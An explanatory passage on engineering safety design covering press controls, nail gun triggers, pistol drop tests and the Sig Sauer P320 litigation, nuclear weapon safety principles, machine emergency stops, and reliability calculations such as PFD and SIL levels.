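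The buttons must also be far enough from the die that the operator cannot let go and reach in before the slide stops. Designers commonly assume that a hand moves at 1.6 meters per second, so if the slide takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the buttons have to be at least 32 centimeters away. The buttons don't protect a helper whose hands are free, so a press with two workers needs a pair for each worker.

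### Nail guns

A nail gun has a finger trigger and a safety tip on its nose, and it fires only when the user is squeezing the trigger and pressing the tip against something. With a full sequential trigger, the user must press the tip against the wood before squeezing, and must release both before the next nail. With a contact trigger, the order doesn't matter, so a carpenter can hold the trigger and bounce the gun along a board, driving a nail at each bounce. This is called bump firing.

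Both guns require two conditions to fire, but a worker who carries a contact-trigger gun with a finger on the trigger has already met one, so any push on the tip fires a nail. NIOSH and OSHA's *Nail Gun Safety*, a guide from the two US agencies for workplace safety, explains that workers tend to hold the gun this way because it weighs about 8 pounds and a four-finger grip feels more natural. The guide describes a 26-year-old carpenter in Idaho who slipped while framing a house in 2007. The tip of the gun hit his head as he fell, and the nail killed him. Investigators found the gun's safety controls intact. In another case, a worker dragging plywood backed into a colleague's gun and was shot in the back with a nail.

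A contact-trigger gun can also fire twice when the user wants one nail, because the recoil lifts the tip and it lands again before the user can release the trigger. A sequential trigger prevents these accidents or makes them much less likely, because in a fall or a bump the trigger is pulled before the tip is pressed, which is the wrong order. It doesn't stop a nail from passing right through the wood or ricocheting off a knot.

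NIOSH and OSHA estimate that the risk of injury is twice as high with a contact trigger as with a sequential one. Much of the evidence comes from Hester Lipscomb, an epidemiologist at Duke University, whose team surveyed union apprentice carpenters in the American Midwest for over a decade. *Musculoskeletal Concerns Do Not Justify Failure to Use Safer Sequential Trigger* (Lipscomb, Nolan and Patterson, 2015) reports the results for 2010 to 2013. Two experienced carpenters on the team collected 2,552 anonymous questionnaires in training-school classrooms, a response rate of 95 percent. The apprentices reported their injuries over the past year and estimated their usual weekly hours with each type of trigger. Of the questionnaires, 743 were complete enough to compare the two triggers.

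| | Contact trigger | Sequential trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 325,420 | 362,008 |
| Acute injuries | 52 | 32 |
| Acute injuries per 10,000 hours | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Muscle and tendon problems per 10,000 hours | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The injury rate was 1.8 times as high with contact triggers as with sequential triggers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.8. Differences between the people using each type of gun could explain some of this, but the ratio was still 1.7 after Lipscomb and colleagues adjusted for training and time in the union. If the injury rate during contact-trigger hours had matched the sequential-trigger rate, there would have been about 61 injuries instead of 84. Training also seemed to help, since trained apprentices had a 40 percent lower injury rate after adjustment. A safer trigger also protects people nearby. Co-workers had shot six apprentices, five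 of them with contact-trigger guns.

This was a survey, not an experiment. Contractors who insisted on sequential triggers may have run safer sites in other ways, and the apprentices had to estimate their hours from memory. Rates per hour may also overstate the advantage of sequential triggers, because bump firing drives more nails in an hour, much as the woodworkers complained that injuries per saw ignore the number of cuts. Another bias could understate that advantage, because some carpenters used contact triggers for sheathing, where no hand has to hold the wood, and sequential triggers for framing, where a stray nail is more likely to hit a hand. The true ratio is uncertain, but two earlier studies by the same group found about twice the risk with contact triggers, and the way the triggers work gives good reason to expect a difference.

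The survey's main purpose was to test whether squeezing the trigger for every nail injures fingers and tendons, as some people feared. Only six apprentices reported such a problem in the past year, three with each trigger. Six cases are too few to rule out a modest difference, but these problems were far rarer than nail wounds. The other common objection to this trigger is that it is slower, and safety officials and manufacturers have long disagreed over whether a standard should require it.

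### Pistols and the drop test

In a striker-fired pistol, a spring drives a pointed rod called the striker into the primer, a small charge at the base of the cartridge that ignites the powder. A catch called the sear holds the striker back. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. Most modern designs also have a firing-pin block, a small part that sits in the striker's path until the trigger moves it aside. If the sear breaks or a jolt shakes it loose while the trigger is at rest, the block should stop the striker before it reaches the primer.

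If either the sear or the block fails, the other can still keep the gun from firing, but pulling the trigger releases both. A finger, a key or a fold of clothing that pulls the trigger far enough will fire the gun even when both parts work. Some pistols therefore add a safeguard at the trigger. A manual safety is a lever that the shooter has to move before the trigger will work. A tabbed trigger has a small tab in its face that must be pressed before the trigger can move back. The tab protects well against a knock from the side, but an object that presses squarely on the trigger may press the tab too.

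A fall can move a pistol's trigger even if nothing touches it. If the pistol lands on its rear end, the frame stops suddenly and the trigger tends to keep moving backward, as it does in a normal pull. The US industry tests for this under a voluntary standard, Z299.5, from the Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute (SAAMI). The magazine Shooting Illustrated has described the procedure in the standard's 2016 edition. Testers load the gun with dummy rounds to give it the right weight, and chamber a case with a live primer but no bullet or powder. They drop the gun 4 feet onto an inch-thick rubber mat on concrete, from at least six angles, and check the primer after each drop. The design passes if the striker has left no mark on the primer.

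Requiring an unmarked primer is stricter than requiring that the gun not fire, because even a light dent means the striker got past the parts that should have held it. SAAMI's *Criteria for Evaluation of New Firearms Designs Under Conditions of Abusive Mishandling* (2016) also contains an exposed-hammer test, a jar-off test and a rotation test. A newer edition came out in 2023, which SAAMI (2023) describes as an aid to manufacturers evaluating new designs.

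Passing a drop test shows that the sample guns did not fire in those particular falls. The test does not cover higher falls, harder floors, angles between the chosen ones, or the effects of years of wear. Because it tests new designs, it cannot catch a badly made pistol that leaves the factory later. It also does not show whether a pistol will fire when something in a holster presses on the trigger.

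### The dispute over the Sig Sauer P320

The gunmaker Sig Sauer introduced the P320 pistol in 2014, and the US military adopted two versions of it, the M17 and M18. In 2017 the retailer Omaha Outdoors showed that the pistol could fire when dropped at a particular angle. Sig Sauer then offered owners a free "voluntary upgrade", which changed the trigger, made the sear lighter and gave it a second notch to catch the striker if it slipped off the first. Lighter parts have less inertia, so a jolt moves them less. According to Outdoor Life's *FBI Report on Sig Sauer 'Uncommanded Discharge' Incident Goes Public* (2025), the company maintains that the original pistol had passed all the industry's tests and fired only when dropped from above the standard height. If that is right, a design can pass its safety tests and still fail in conditions just outside them.

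In the later dispute, more than 100 people had alleged by late 2024 that their pistols fired in or near their holsters. Some critics claim that the pistol can fire with the trigger at rest because its internal parts slip. Others claim that the trigger is too easy to move by accident and that the pistol should have a tab or a manual safety as standard. A pistol could have the second fault without the first, so evidence against one claim is not necessarily evidence against the other.

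In July 2024, a Michigan police officer's M18 pistol fired in its holster while he stood among colleagues with keys and other objects in his hands. The officer and others present denied that anything had pressed the trigger. TWZ's *Army's Sig P320 Derived Pistols Will Remain Unchanged After Concerning FBI Report* (2025) reports that FBI gunsmiths who examined the pistol found a worn and chipped sear and a firing-pin block spring that was not fully seated. They also found that a key could pull the trigger while the pistol was in its holster, and that this left a scrape near one already on the trigger guard. The FBI drew no conclusion from the scrape.

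The gunsmiths then tested the block by forcing the sear off the striker with a punch. The block stopped the striker in all of the first 100 trials. They then made about 50 more attempts after pressing the slide and frame together and pulling them apart, to imitate an officer running or fighting. The striker fired the primer in nine of these attempts and dented it in six. It also fired a primer once without this handling first. A brand-new M18 from the same police force fired a primer under the same procedure.

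In all of these tests, somebody had already removed the sear by hand. The results therefore concern only the last barrier and do not show that the sear can slip on its own. The FBI concluded that its examination did not independently provide evidence that the pistol had fired uncommanded, but indicated that this might be possible if the sear lost its hold.

Sig Sauer objected that the punch had also moved the trigger, since the two parts are connected, and that this would have released the block as designed. It also pointed out that the FBI had cut a window in the slide to watch the spring, removing the wall that keeps the spring in place. Both objections are reasonable, although the first does not obviously explain why the block worked 100 times in a row and began to fail only after the gunsmiths had handled the pistol. According to the company, it then built a test fixture with the FBI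 and the Michigan police, and the FBI used it to force the sear off 565 times, with 19 different striker assemblies, without marking a primer. Zero failures in 565 trials suggests a failure rate below about one in 190 under the same conditions. The company did not tell TWZ whether the testers also pressed and pulled the slide, the handling that had caused most of the failures.

The US Air Force instead inspected the pistols it already had. The inspection began in July 2025, after a bullet from an M18 killed Airman Brayden Lovan at a base in Wyoming. By January 2026, inspectors had examined 113,479 of the 117,864 M18s in use, and Task & Purpose's *Final Air Force review finds M18 pistols 'safe, reliable'* (2026) reports that they rated 98.6 percent satisfactory. The rest, about 1,600 pistols, had defects such as lightly pitted parts or needed repair or adjustment. None had a condition that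 could have caused an uncommanded discharge, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF releases final results of M18 MHS supplemental inspection* (2026). Lovan's death turned out to be poor evidence against the pistol, because two airmen later admitted to making false statements about the shooting and testified that someone had aimed a pistol at him.

An inspection on this scale should find random failures, such as a cracked sear or a missing spring, if they are at all common. It is much less likely to find systematic ones, because inspectors compare each pistol with what the design calls for. If the design were at fault, all 113,479 pistols could have the same weakness and still pass. The M18s in military service also have a manual safety that many police and civilian P320s lack, so their record shows little about how easily the trigger moves on a pistol without one.

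In an August 2026 statement quoted by Sig Sauer (2026), the Pentagon reported that it had fired more than 1.5 million rounds in tests and had traced every alleged uncommanded discharge it had investigated to a pull of the trigger. This supports the company on the first claim. Whether it does so on the second depends largely on what pulled the trigger in each case.

Congress exempted firearms from the CPSC's authority, so no federal safety agency can settle the matter by ordering a recall, and much of the argument has taken place in court. The company has lost three jury trials:

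- In June 2024, a federal jury in Georgia awarded 2.35 million dollars to Robert Lang, whose pistol shot him in the thigh as he took it out of its holster. It was the first verdict to find the company liable for such a discharge, WBUR (2024) reported, and the jury faulted the design for lacking a trigger safety. The trial judge upheld the award, but in February 2026 the appeal judges seemed troubled that Lang could not explain how the gun had gone off, according to Riggall (2026), in *11th Circ. Notes Lack Of Info On Why Gun Fired*.
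- In November 2024, a Philadelphia jury awarded 11 million dollars to George Abrahams. He had zipped his holstered pistol into a trouser pocket, and it fired as he went downstairs, as Rubinkam (2024), in *Gunmaker Sig Sauer ordered to pay $11 million to Philadelphia man*, reported. A judge later removed the punitive part of the award and left the finding of a defect in place.
- In November 2026, a federal jury in New York found for Michael Colwell, a police officer whose pistol fired in its holster during a training drill. Sig Sauer will appeal, according to AmmoSight's *Sig Sauer to Seek Post-Trial Relief, Appeal New York P320 Verdict* (2026).

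Other juries have sided with the company. A federal jury in New Hampshire earlier rejected a claim by Kyle Guay, who believed his pistol had fired without a trigger pull. The judge found his account credible but ruled he had not proved his case, Legal Newsline's *Plaintiff in failed gun mishap lawsuit wants new trial against SIG Sauer* reports. In August 2026, a jury in Maine unanimously found no defect in the pistol of David Cole, a detective whose gun fired in its holster while he was holding his jacket in both hands, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Finds No Gun Defect, Sides With Sig Sauer* (2026). By the company's count, 26 cases have ended in dismissals or verdicts in its favor.

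At least two of the winning plaintiffs did not rely on the claim that the pistol fires with its trigger at rest. Abrahams did not deny that the trigger had moved, according to ABC News' *Sig Sauer ordered to pay $11 million to Philadelphia man*, and the company's lawyer has stated that both sides in Colwell's case agreed on this too. Both cases were about whether a better design would have kept the trigger from moving by accident. Sig Sauer replies that a pistol should fire when its trigger moves, and that nobody has shown that a tab would have prevented these injuries. In a Florida case, it has also argued that the missing safety was an option the owners chose not to buy, according to Bolado's *Sig Sauer Says Gun's Alleged Defects Are Features, Not Flaws* (2026). Five verdicts under different states' laws cannot settle an engineering question, but they suggest that the claim about the trigger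 has fared better than the claim about slipping parts.

### Nuclear weapons

The strictest requirements of this kind apply to nuclear weapons. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), by two engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, reports that US nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. In some accidents the conventional explosive went off, and two, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattered radioactive material widely.

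Crews of early nuclear weapons kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it only when the aircraft was on its way, so until then there was no complete weapon to go off. The military stopped doing this when it wanted weapons ready at once and began to put them on missiles, where nobody could insert the capsule in flight. Designers then had to provide the same protection in a weapon that was always complete.

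Engineers at first guessed at what an accident would do and relied on the damage to make the weapon safe. They assumed, for instance, that a fire would melt soldered joints and so break the circuits. They built elaborate probability models on such assumptions, but as Plummer and Greenwood point out, some had no technical basis. A short circuit might disable the weapon or cause further damage that nobody could predict, and charred insulation can't be relied on to insulate.

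Accidents can also resemble deliberate use. In 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. One came down under its parachute, much as it would have in an attack. A safety device that only checked whether the bomb had left the aircraft would have given no protection. Similarly, the carpenter's fall in Idaho pressed the tip of the nail gun just as a board would have.

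Starting in the late 1960s, Sandia developed a method that depends much less on predicting the accident. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes three principles.

**Isolation** means surrounding the parts that could cause a detonation with a barrier that keeps out electrical and other energy. A perfect barrier would make the weapon safe but unusable, so the barrier needs a way through that opens only on command.

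**Incompatibility** means that the command must be unlike anything an accident could produce. Ordinary power is unsuitable because damaged wiring can deliver it to the wrong place. Wolfgang's example of a signal to avoid is a common commercial supply voltage. The weapons instead use a long, complex pattern, and the device that receives it works like a combination lock. Most of these devices lock up after a wrong pattern, which prevents a series of random signals from eventually matching the right one.

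**Inoperability** covers accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. Designers choose a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and make it fragile enough that a fire ruins it well before the barrier fails. As with an electrical fuse, the hazard itself disables the system.

Designers use these principles to meet two numerical limits. In 1968, Carl Walske, chairman of a committee that linked the US military with the weapons laboratories, set maximum probabilities for a premature nuclear detonation. The chance must not exceed one in a billion over the life of each weapon in normal storage and handling, or one in a million in any single fire, crash or other abnormal event.

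No laboratory can demonstrate such figures by testing whole weapons. Even to verify a failure probability of one in a million for a single safety device, Wolfgang estimates that engineers would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than they would ever build for the weapons. Designers instead use two devices in series, each with a failure probability of no more than one in a thousand, which is much easier to verify. The combined probability is then no more than one in a million, but only if the devices fail independently. Designers therefore use two different types of mechanism, each with its own pattern, so that one cause is less likely to defeat both. Plummer and Greenwood admit that limited space sometimes prevents full separation, as when both devices must rely on the same fragile part.

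The accident record is reassuring, but it supports a much weaker claim than the one-in-a-million limit. Even if all 32 accidents had been equally severe tests of complete weapons, the absence of a detonation would show with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of one was below about 9 percent per accident. In fact, several involved weapons without their nuclear capsules. Confidence in the limit has to come from tests of the separate devices and from analysis of how they could fail together. A safety group with its own funding and management reviews that analysis and lists every departure from the principles, rather than rating a weapon as acceptable or not.

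## How do designers make sure that a machine can be stopped?

Even a machine that never starts by accident needs a way to be stopped, because a worker's sleeve can catch in it while it is running as intended. Most machines have several ways, because people stop them for different reasons.

A calender, for example, squeezes rubber or paper into sheets between heavy rolls. At the end of a shift, the operator presses the normal stop, which brings the rolls safely to rest. If the rolls catch someone's sleeve, anyone nearby can press the emergency stop, which halts the rolls quickly, overrides the other controls and stays engaged until somebody resets it. When the operator has to feed in new material with a guard open, the rolls turn only while the operator holds down a hold-to-run control. Before changing a bearing, a mechanic uses a lockable isolator to disconnect the machine from its energy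 supply, so that neither a colleague nor a fault can start it.

### The legal rules

Sections 1.2.1 to 1.2.6 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation set out the main rules for stopping a machine. The European Commission's guide to the older directive explains the reasons for most of them.

Every machine must have a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and this control must have priority over the start controls. One operator's start command then cannot override a stop command from a colleague at another workstation. The European Commission says the rule also covers a jammed start button, so the machine must still stop while it is receiving a continuous start command. In a simple motor starter, the wiring provides this priority because the stop button cuts off the relay's current even while the start button is pressed.

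Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, even if the power fails or comes back during the stop. The new regulation extends this rule to the loss of a network connection, which the directive did not mention. It also requires that a failed wireless link not lead to a hazardous situation. A designer can meet this requirement by having the remote control send a continuous signal and making the machine stop when the signal ends.

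After the machine has stopped, the control system must cut off the power to its motors, because a fault could otherwise start them again. A designer may add a second stop control that leaves the power on, for instance to allow a quick restart, but the machine then needs a monitor that keeps it at rest.

The European Union has further rules for the emergency stop:

- It must work in every operating mode. Many machines have a selector for normal running, setting up and maintenance, and the selected mode overrides every other control except the emergency stop.
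- It must stay engaged after the person lets go, until somebody deliberately releases it.
- It must be impossible to engage the device without giving a stop command. Otherwise a button could stick in the pressed position while the machine kept running, and people would assume that the machine was safe.
- Releasing it must not restart the machine. It may only allow somebody to restart the machine with the normal start control.

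*Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a report from a German institute for occupational safety, adds that it should be possible to reset an emergency stop only where it was triggered. The person resetting it can then check that nobody is still in danger.

People also have to be able to find the control quickly. Emergency stops are usually red buttons on a yellow background, but the European Commission recommends foot controls or bars where a machine might trap both of the operator's hands. Workers can stop a conveyor from any point along it by pulling a rope. Some machines need emergency stops inside the danger zone, for people who cannot get out before the machine starts.

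The regulation also covers machines whose control software changes as it learns, though not AI agents that operate only other software. The designer must prevent both the operator and the machine from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also be correctable at all times.

### Stop categories

The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop.

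| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control removes the motor's power immediately, and the motor coasts unless a separate brake stops it. | A fan with little momentum |
| 1 | The motor uses its power to brake, and the control removes the power once it has stopped. | A heavy centrifuge |
| 2 | The motor uses its power to brake, and the power stays on afterwards to hold it in position. | A machine tool that must not shift while the operator measures the workpiece |

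An emergency stop may use category 0 or 1 but not category 2, which leaves the motor powered, so a fault could make it move.

Category 0 removes the power immediately, but this is not always the fastest way to stop the machine. A heavy drum can coast for a long time without power, while braking it with the motor may stop it much faster. The designer therefore has to compare the stopping times for each machine.

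In a simple category 1 stop, the drive begins to brake the motor and a timer removes the power after a fixed delay. Werner and colleagues warn that if the braking fails, nothing detects the failure until the delay is over. With a five-second delay, the motor could keep running at full speed, or even accelerate, for all that time. A better design measures the speed throughout braking and removes the power as soon as the motor is not slowing down enough. Werner and colleagues consider this essential for sugar centrifuges, whose drums weigh tons and could break loose if the load becomes unbalanced.

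### Removing the power without relying on the program

Many machines control the speed of a motor with a frequency inverter, which converts the mains supply into direct current. Six transistors then switch that current on and off in a pattern that creates a rotating magnetic field in the motor and so makes it turn. A microprocessor calculates the pattern and sends it to the transistors as a stream of pulses.

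The pulses pass through optocouplers, components that turn an electrical signal into light and back again. They keep the microprocessor electrically separate from the high voltages at the transistors. An optocoupler needs a supply voltage to work, and when somebody presses the emergency stop, a circuit cuts off that supply. The microprocessor may keep sending pulses, but they no longer reach the transistors, so the motor has no rotating field and produces no turning force. Engineers call this safe torque off.

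*Safety concept*, part of a manual from the drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive, describes a similar arrangement in a commercial product. Pressing a latching emergency stop button operates a safety relay, which disconnects the 24-volt supply to the parts that send pulses to the transistors.

This method is fail-safe against many faults because the pulses depend on a continuous supply. Their pattern, like the signal that unlocks a nuclear weapon, is also too complex for a random fault to produce, so a broken transistor cannot keep the motor turning. According to Werner and colleagues, the shaft can still jerk if certain pairs of transistors fail at the same time, by up to half a turn in some motors. That could injure the fingers of someone clamping a tool into a milling machine by hand, so such a machine may also need a mechanical brake.

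The circuit that cuts off the supply can fail too. Some drives therefore divide the transistors into an upper and a lower group, each with its own cut-off. Current can flow through the motor only if transistors in both groups are on, so either cut-off is enough to stop it.

A failed cut-off may go unnoticed until somebody needs it, so the machine has to test both cut-offs. Where a test would interrupt the work, the relevant standard accepts intervals from a day to a year, depending on how reliable the stop has to be. Werner and colleagues add that the control system should not rely on the operator to remember these tests, and must prevent the machine from running if one is overdue.

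### When the stop and the controller share a part

It would be cheaper to connect the stop button to the microprocessor and let the program stop the motor, but the button would then work only as long as the microprocessor did. Suppose an error leaves the microprocessor sending pulses for full speed without reading its inputs. The operator sees the machine racing and presses the button. The button's contacts open and the signal to the microprocessor changes, but the program never reads it, so the pulses continue and the motor keeps running. The fault that made the stop necessary has also disabled it. This is a common-cause failure, like a knock that presses two neighboring start buttons, and it removes most of the benefit of having a stop.

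Machine safety standards grade control systems from "a" to "e" by how dependable they are. Werner and colleagues report that a stop relying on the microprocessor alone can reach only "b", which is too low for most uses on machinery. The designer therefore has to add an independent channel, such as a large relay that disconnects the drive from the mains.

*Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives some evidence on why controllers fail. According to a news report on it, *60% of control system accidents `are waiting to happen`*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44 percent of 34 incidents and changes after commissioning in another 20 percent. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, so the exact shares may not hold today. But these mistakes are systematic, and a second controller built to the same specification would probably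 repeat them. A relay that cuts off the power does not run the program, so it cannot share the program's errors.

A separate stop system can still use computers. A stop that monitors speed needs some calculation, and designers commonly use two processors that compare their results, each with its own means of cutting off the power.

Complete separation is difficult in a category 1 stop because the motor depends on the drive to brake. If the drive fails, the independent channel can still remove the power, but then the motor coasts. A duplicate power section would avoid this, but Werner and colleagues know of no frequency inverter that has one. They consider coasting unacceptable on a calender when people work close to where the rolls meet. Such a machine may need a spring-applied brake like the one on a lift motor.

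### Controls that the operator must hold down

An operator who faints cannot press a stop button. A hold-to-run control, often called a dead man's switch, stops the machine unless the operator keeps holding it. It became important on electric trams and trains, where the driver often worked alone. A steam locomotive also carried a fireman, who could usually stop the train if the driver collapsed. On many electric trains, releasing the handle or pedal cuts off the power and applies the brakes.

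This design can fail if something other than an alert driver holds the control down. In 2003 a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the weight of his body kept the pedal pressed. The train derailed on a curve, and seven people died, including the driver. Some pedals now have to be held in a middle position, which a slumped body is less likely to do. Many trains also have a vigilance device like the one at Lac-Mégantic, which requires the driver to respond to a signal every minute or so.

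People also disable these controls on purpose. A motorboat may have a cord that connects the driver to a switch and stops the engine if the driver falls overboard. Some drivers attach the cord to the boat instead of themselves for convenience, and people have died as a result.

In factories, hold-to-run controls mainly protect workers who must run a machine with a guard open, for example to set it up. The European Union's regulation has four conditions for this mode:

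- The selector must disable all other modes.
- Hazardous parts may move only while the operator holds down a control.
- They may move only under less risky conditions, such as low speed.
- The machine's sensors must not be able to set off a hazardous movement. On an automatic machine, a sensor that detects a workpiece may start the next step, and a worker's hand could trigger it.

If the machine cannot meet all four, the designer has to make the working area safe in some other way.

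A frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it, so some machines have a three-stage switch that allows movement only when the worker presses it halfway. Letting go stops the machine, and squeezing hard has the same effect as an emergency stop. Werner and colleagues advise that a machine with a simpler two-stage switch should have an emergency stop within reach.

The regulation does not require an emergency stop on portable machines that the user holds or guides by hand. The main reason is probably that the user already has a hand on the control. Letting go of a drill's trigger is quicker than finding a separate button, and reaching for a button would mean taking a hand off a running tool. The European Commission also accepts the trigger of a portable pesticide sprayer as its stop control. The argument is weaker for tools with a button that locks the trigger on. A grinding disc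 also keeps spinning for a while after the user releases the trigger. Lawn mower blades can do the same, so US law requires the blades of walk-behind mowers to stop within three seconds of the user letting go.

### Isolation for maintenance

A motor that cannot turn may still have a dangerous voltage at its terminals. Safe torque off blocks the pulses but leaves the drive connected to the mains, so an electrician who opens the machine could get a shock. Werner and colleagues warn that even a switch marked "emergency off" may stop the machine without isolating it.

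The European Union requires every machine to have a separate means of isolating it from all its energy sources. Workers must be able to lock the isolator if reconnection could endanger anyone, or if they cannot check from every place they can reach that the energy is still off. For a machine with a plug, unplugging it is enough as long as the worker can always see that it is still unplugged.

Isolation does not remove energy already stored in the machine. Capacitors may hold a charge, hoses may contain fluid under pressure, and a raised part can fall. The designer has to provide a safe way to release this energy. Some circuits may stay connected, for example to light the interior or hold up a part, but they need special precautions.

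### The limits of an emergency stop

Stopping a machine can be dangerous. A sudden stop may tip it over or break its parts, and a motor holding up a load will drop it when the power goes off. An emergency stop always ends with the motor's power off, so a machine with a suspended load also needs a brake. Werner and colleagues recommend testing this brake regularly by having the motor push against it with 1.3 times the maximum load.

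Some functions, such as cooling or dust extraction, have to continue after the stop. Stopping the machine may not be enough, because a person can still be trapped between its rolls. In that case, the emergency stop has to open the rolls or allow somebody to open them. The regulation does not require an emergency stop where it would not reduce the risk, for example because it could not stop the machine faster than the normal control does.

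When machines work together, the regulation requires stop controls to stop all connected equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. If a conveyor feeds a shredder, for example, stopping only the conveyor does not help someone whose arm is in the shredder. Large installations may have separate stopping zones, but the European Commission expects the manufacturer to mark clearly which machines belong to each zone. A machine still running in one zone must not endanger people in a zone that has stopped.

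Even a perfect emergency stop works only after someone has noticed the danger and reached the control. If a worker's sleeve is caught between rolls that draw in material at half a meter per second, and the worker takes one second to press the button, the rolls will pull in half a meter of sleeve before they begin to slow, and the worker may already be injured.

The European Union's regulation therefore calls emergency stops "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". An interlocked guard, by contrast, gives a stop command as soon as somebody opens it, before a hand gets near the rolls. If a worker could still reach the rolls before they stop, the guard must also stay locked until the danger has passed.

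## How reliable can a safety function be shown to be?

A safety function may not be needed for years, and a part that has broken in the meantime can look just like one that works. Engineers therefore estimate how likely the function is to fail when it is needed. They can do this fairly well for random failures of ordinary hardware, but it is much harder for software, whose failures are all systematic.

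*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand for Norwegian engineering students, uses a storage tank as an example. A control system fills the tank, and a fault in it could make the tank overflow. To guard against this, a separate safety function uses a sensor to measure the level, a logic unit to read the sensor, and a valve to shut off the flow if the level gets too high.

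### Failure rates and hidden failures

The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per hour. If the rate is constant, the probability that a device survives for a time t is exp(-λt). A device that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has a probability of exp(-0.05), or about 95 percent, of surviving 500 hours. When λt is small, the probability of failure is close to λt, which here is 5 percent.

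A rate of one failure per million hours means that about nine in every thousand devices will fail each year during their normal working life. It does not mean that a device will last a million hours, which is 114 years. New devices fail more often because of manufacturing defects, and old ones because of wear. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, considers a constant failure rate reasonable for electronics. For mechanical parts such as valves, engineers can treat the rate as constant over a short period and recalculate it regularly.

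Failures also differ in their effects. A safe failure triggers the safety function when it isn't needed, as when the tank's valve closes by itself. A dangerous failure prevents the function from working. The same fault can be either, depending on the use. A valve stuck open is dangerous if it has to stop the flow into a tank, but not if it has to drain the tank in an emergency.

A dangerous failure is detected if the system's own diagnostics reveal it quickly, and undetected if it stays hidden until a test or a real emergency. A welded contact in a simple stop button is a dangerous undetected failure. Undetected failures usually matter most, because they can leave people unprotected for months instead of hours.

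### The probability of failure on demand

A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act, such as the level in the tank rising too high. The average probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the probability that the function is in a dangerous failed state when a demand occurs. It is also the fraction of time the tank is unprotected.

Suppose that the sensor, logic unit and valve together have a rate of undetected dangerous failures of one per million hours. The operator tests them once a year, or every 8,760 hours, and repairs anything that has failed. Just after a test, the probability of a hidden failure is zero. It then rises in almost a straight line to λT, or 0.0088, just before the next test, where T is the time between tests. The average is half of this:

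PFD = λT/2 = 0.0044

The function would therefore fail on about one demand in 230. Testing twice a year would halve the figure.

This assumes that the test finds every fault. Lundteigen points out that an operator can test valves one at a time but may be unable to test a full plant shutdown, in which many valves draw on the same hydraulic supply at once. If the yearly test finds only 90 percent of failures and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the PFD nearly doubles, to 0.0083. More than half of that figure comes from the 10 percent of failures that the test misses.

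### Safety integrity levels

Machinery standards grade control systems by letter, but IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels. For functions demanded no more than once a year, it assigns each level a range for the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

| Level | Average PFD | Share of demands on which the function fails |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
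| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. The SIL 4 band then runs from one dangerous failure per billion hours to one per hundred million hours.

To choose a level, engineers first ask whether they need a safety function. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives priority to removing the hazard through design, as the European machinery rules do. If a risk remains, the engineers estimate how often demands will occur and decide how often they can tolerate an accident. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* explains that the required PFD follows from these two rates.

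Suppose the tank's control system would overfill it once in 10 years, and the owner can tolerate an overflow once in 2,000 years. The safety function must then fail on no more than one demand in 200, which is a PFD of 0.005 and in the SIL 2 band. With perfect yearly tests, the function has a PFD of 0.0044 and meets this target. If the tests miss a tenth of the failures, its PFD is 0.0083, which is too high for this tank but still in the SIL 2 band.

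The tolerable rate is a judgment about acceptable risk, and for a new plant the demand rate may be little better than a guess. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) therefore also describes qualitative methods, and lets the choice of method depend on the industry and the circumstances.

A function needs more than a PFD in the right band to meet the corresponding SIL. The calculation above covers only random failures, but IEC (2022) emphasizes that safety integrity also covers systematic failures, such as software faults. The standard therefore also sets minimum redundancy and prescribes methods for preventing and finding design mistakes, with stricter requirements at higher SILs.

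It is uncertain how much these methods achieve. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it astonishing that users of the standard still did not agree on what following its practices proves about a system's reliability. The 61508 Association expects a third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). It will distinguish more clearly between the level a function requires and the protection against systematic failures that its parts achieve. That should reduce confusion, but it will not provide evidence of how much the methods achieve.

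### Redundancy and common causes

The owner of the tank could install a second sensor, logic unit and valve, so that either set can stop the flow. Engineers call each complete set a channel. If the two channels fail independently and the operator tests them at the same time, the probability that both have failed is:

PFD = (λT)²/3 = 0.000026

Multiplying the two averages would give (λT)²/4, which is too low. *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics*, a text on safety systems, explains that both channels are more likely to have failed as the next test approaches. Even channels with nothing in common therefore tend to be out of action at the same time.

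Most real channels do have something in common. They may contain the same model of valve, stand in the same damp room, or depend on the same maintenance worker. The usual way to include this is the beta factor, β, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause and disable both channels. Engineers treat the shared causes as if they were a single extra channel that both depend on:

PFD = ((1-β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

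If β is 0.1, the independent failures contribute 0.00002 and the shared ones 0.00044.

| Arrangement | PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |
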